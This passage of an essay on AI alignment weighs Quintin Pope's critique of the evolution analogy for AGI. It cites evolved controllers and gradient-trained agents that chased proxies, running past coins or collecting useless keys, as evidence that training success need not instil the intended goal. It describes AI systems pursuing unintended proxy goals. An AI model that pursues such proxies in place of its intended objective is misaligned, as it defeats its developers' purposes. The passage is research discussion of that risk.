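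Quintin Pope, in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), replies that natural selection did not shape people's values directly. It acted on genes, which set up the brain's learning process and internal rewards, and people then learned their values during their lives. Gradient training, by contrast, adjusts the network that produces the behaviour, so Pope considers human learning within a lifetime a better guide than evolution to how training shapes an AI system's values.

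Pope's objection is strong against direct comparisons with human evolution, but much weaker against the experiments with evolved controllers. The light-seeking Khepera and the Doom player did not learn during their lifetimes. Evolution set the weights that controlled their behaviour, much as gradient training does. The agents that ran past coins and collected useless keys were trained by gradients, so adjusting the weights directly doesn't prevent a policy from pursuing a proxy.

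Those agents support Yudkowsky's conclusion that success in training need not produce the intended goal, without relying on the analogy with human evolution. They don't show how often this happens or how far the goals of more capable systems will diverge from the intended ones. Both depend on the training data and on the training method's biases, which can differ even between two gradient-based methods. In Suau and colleagues' maze with ice, for example, PPO failed, while DQN succeeded when it had a large enough store of past experience.
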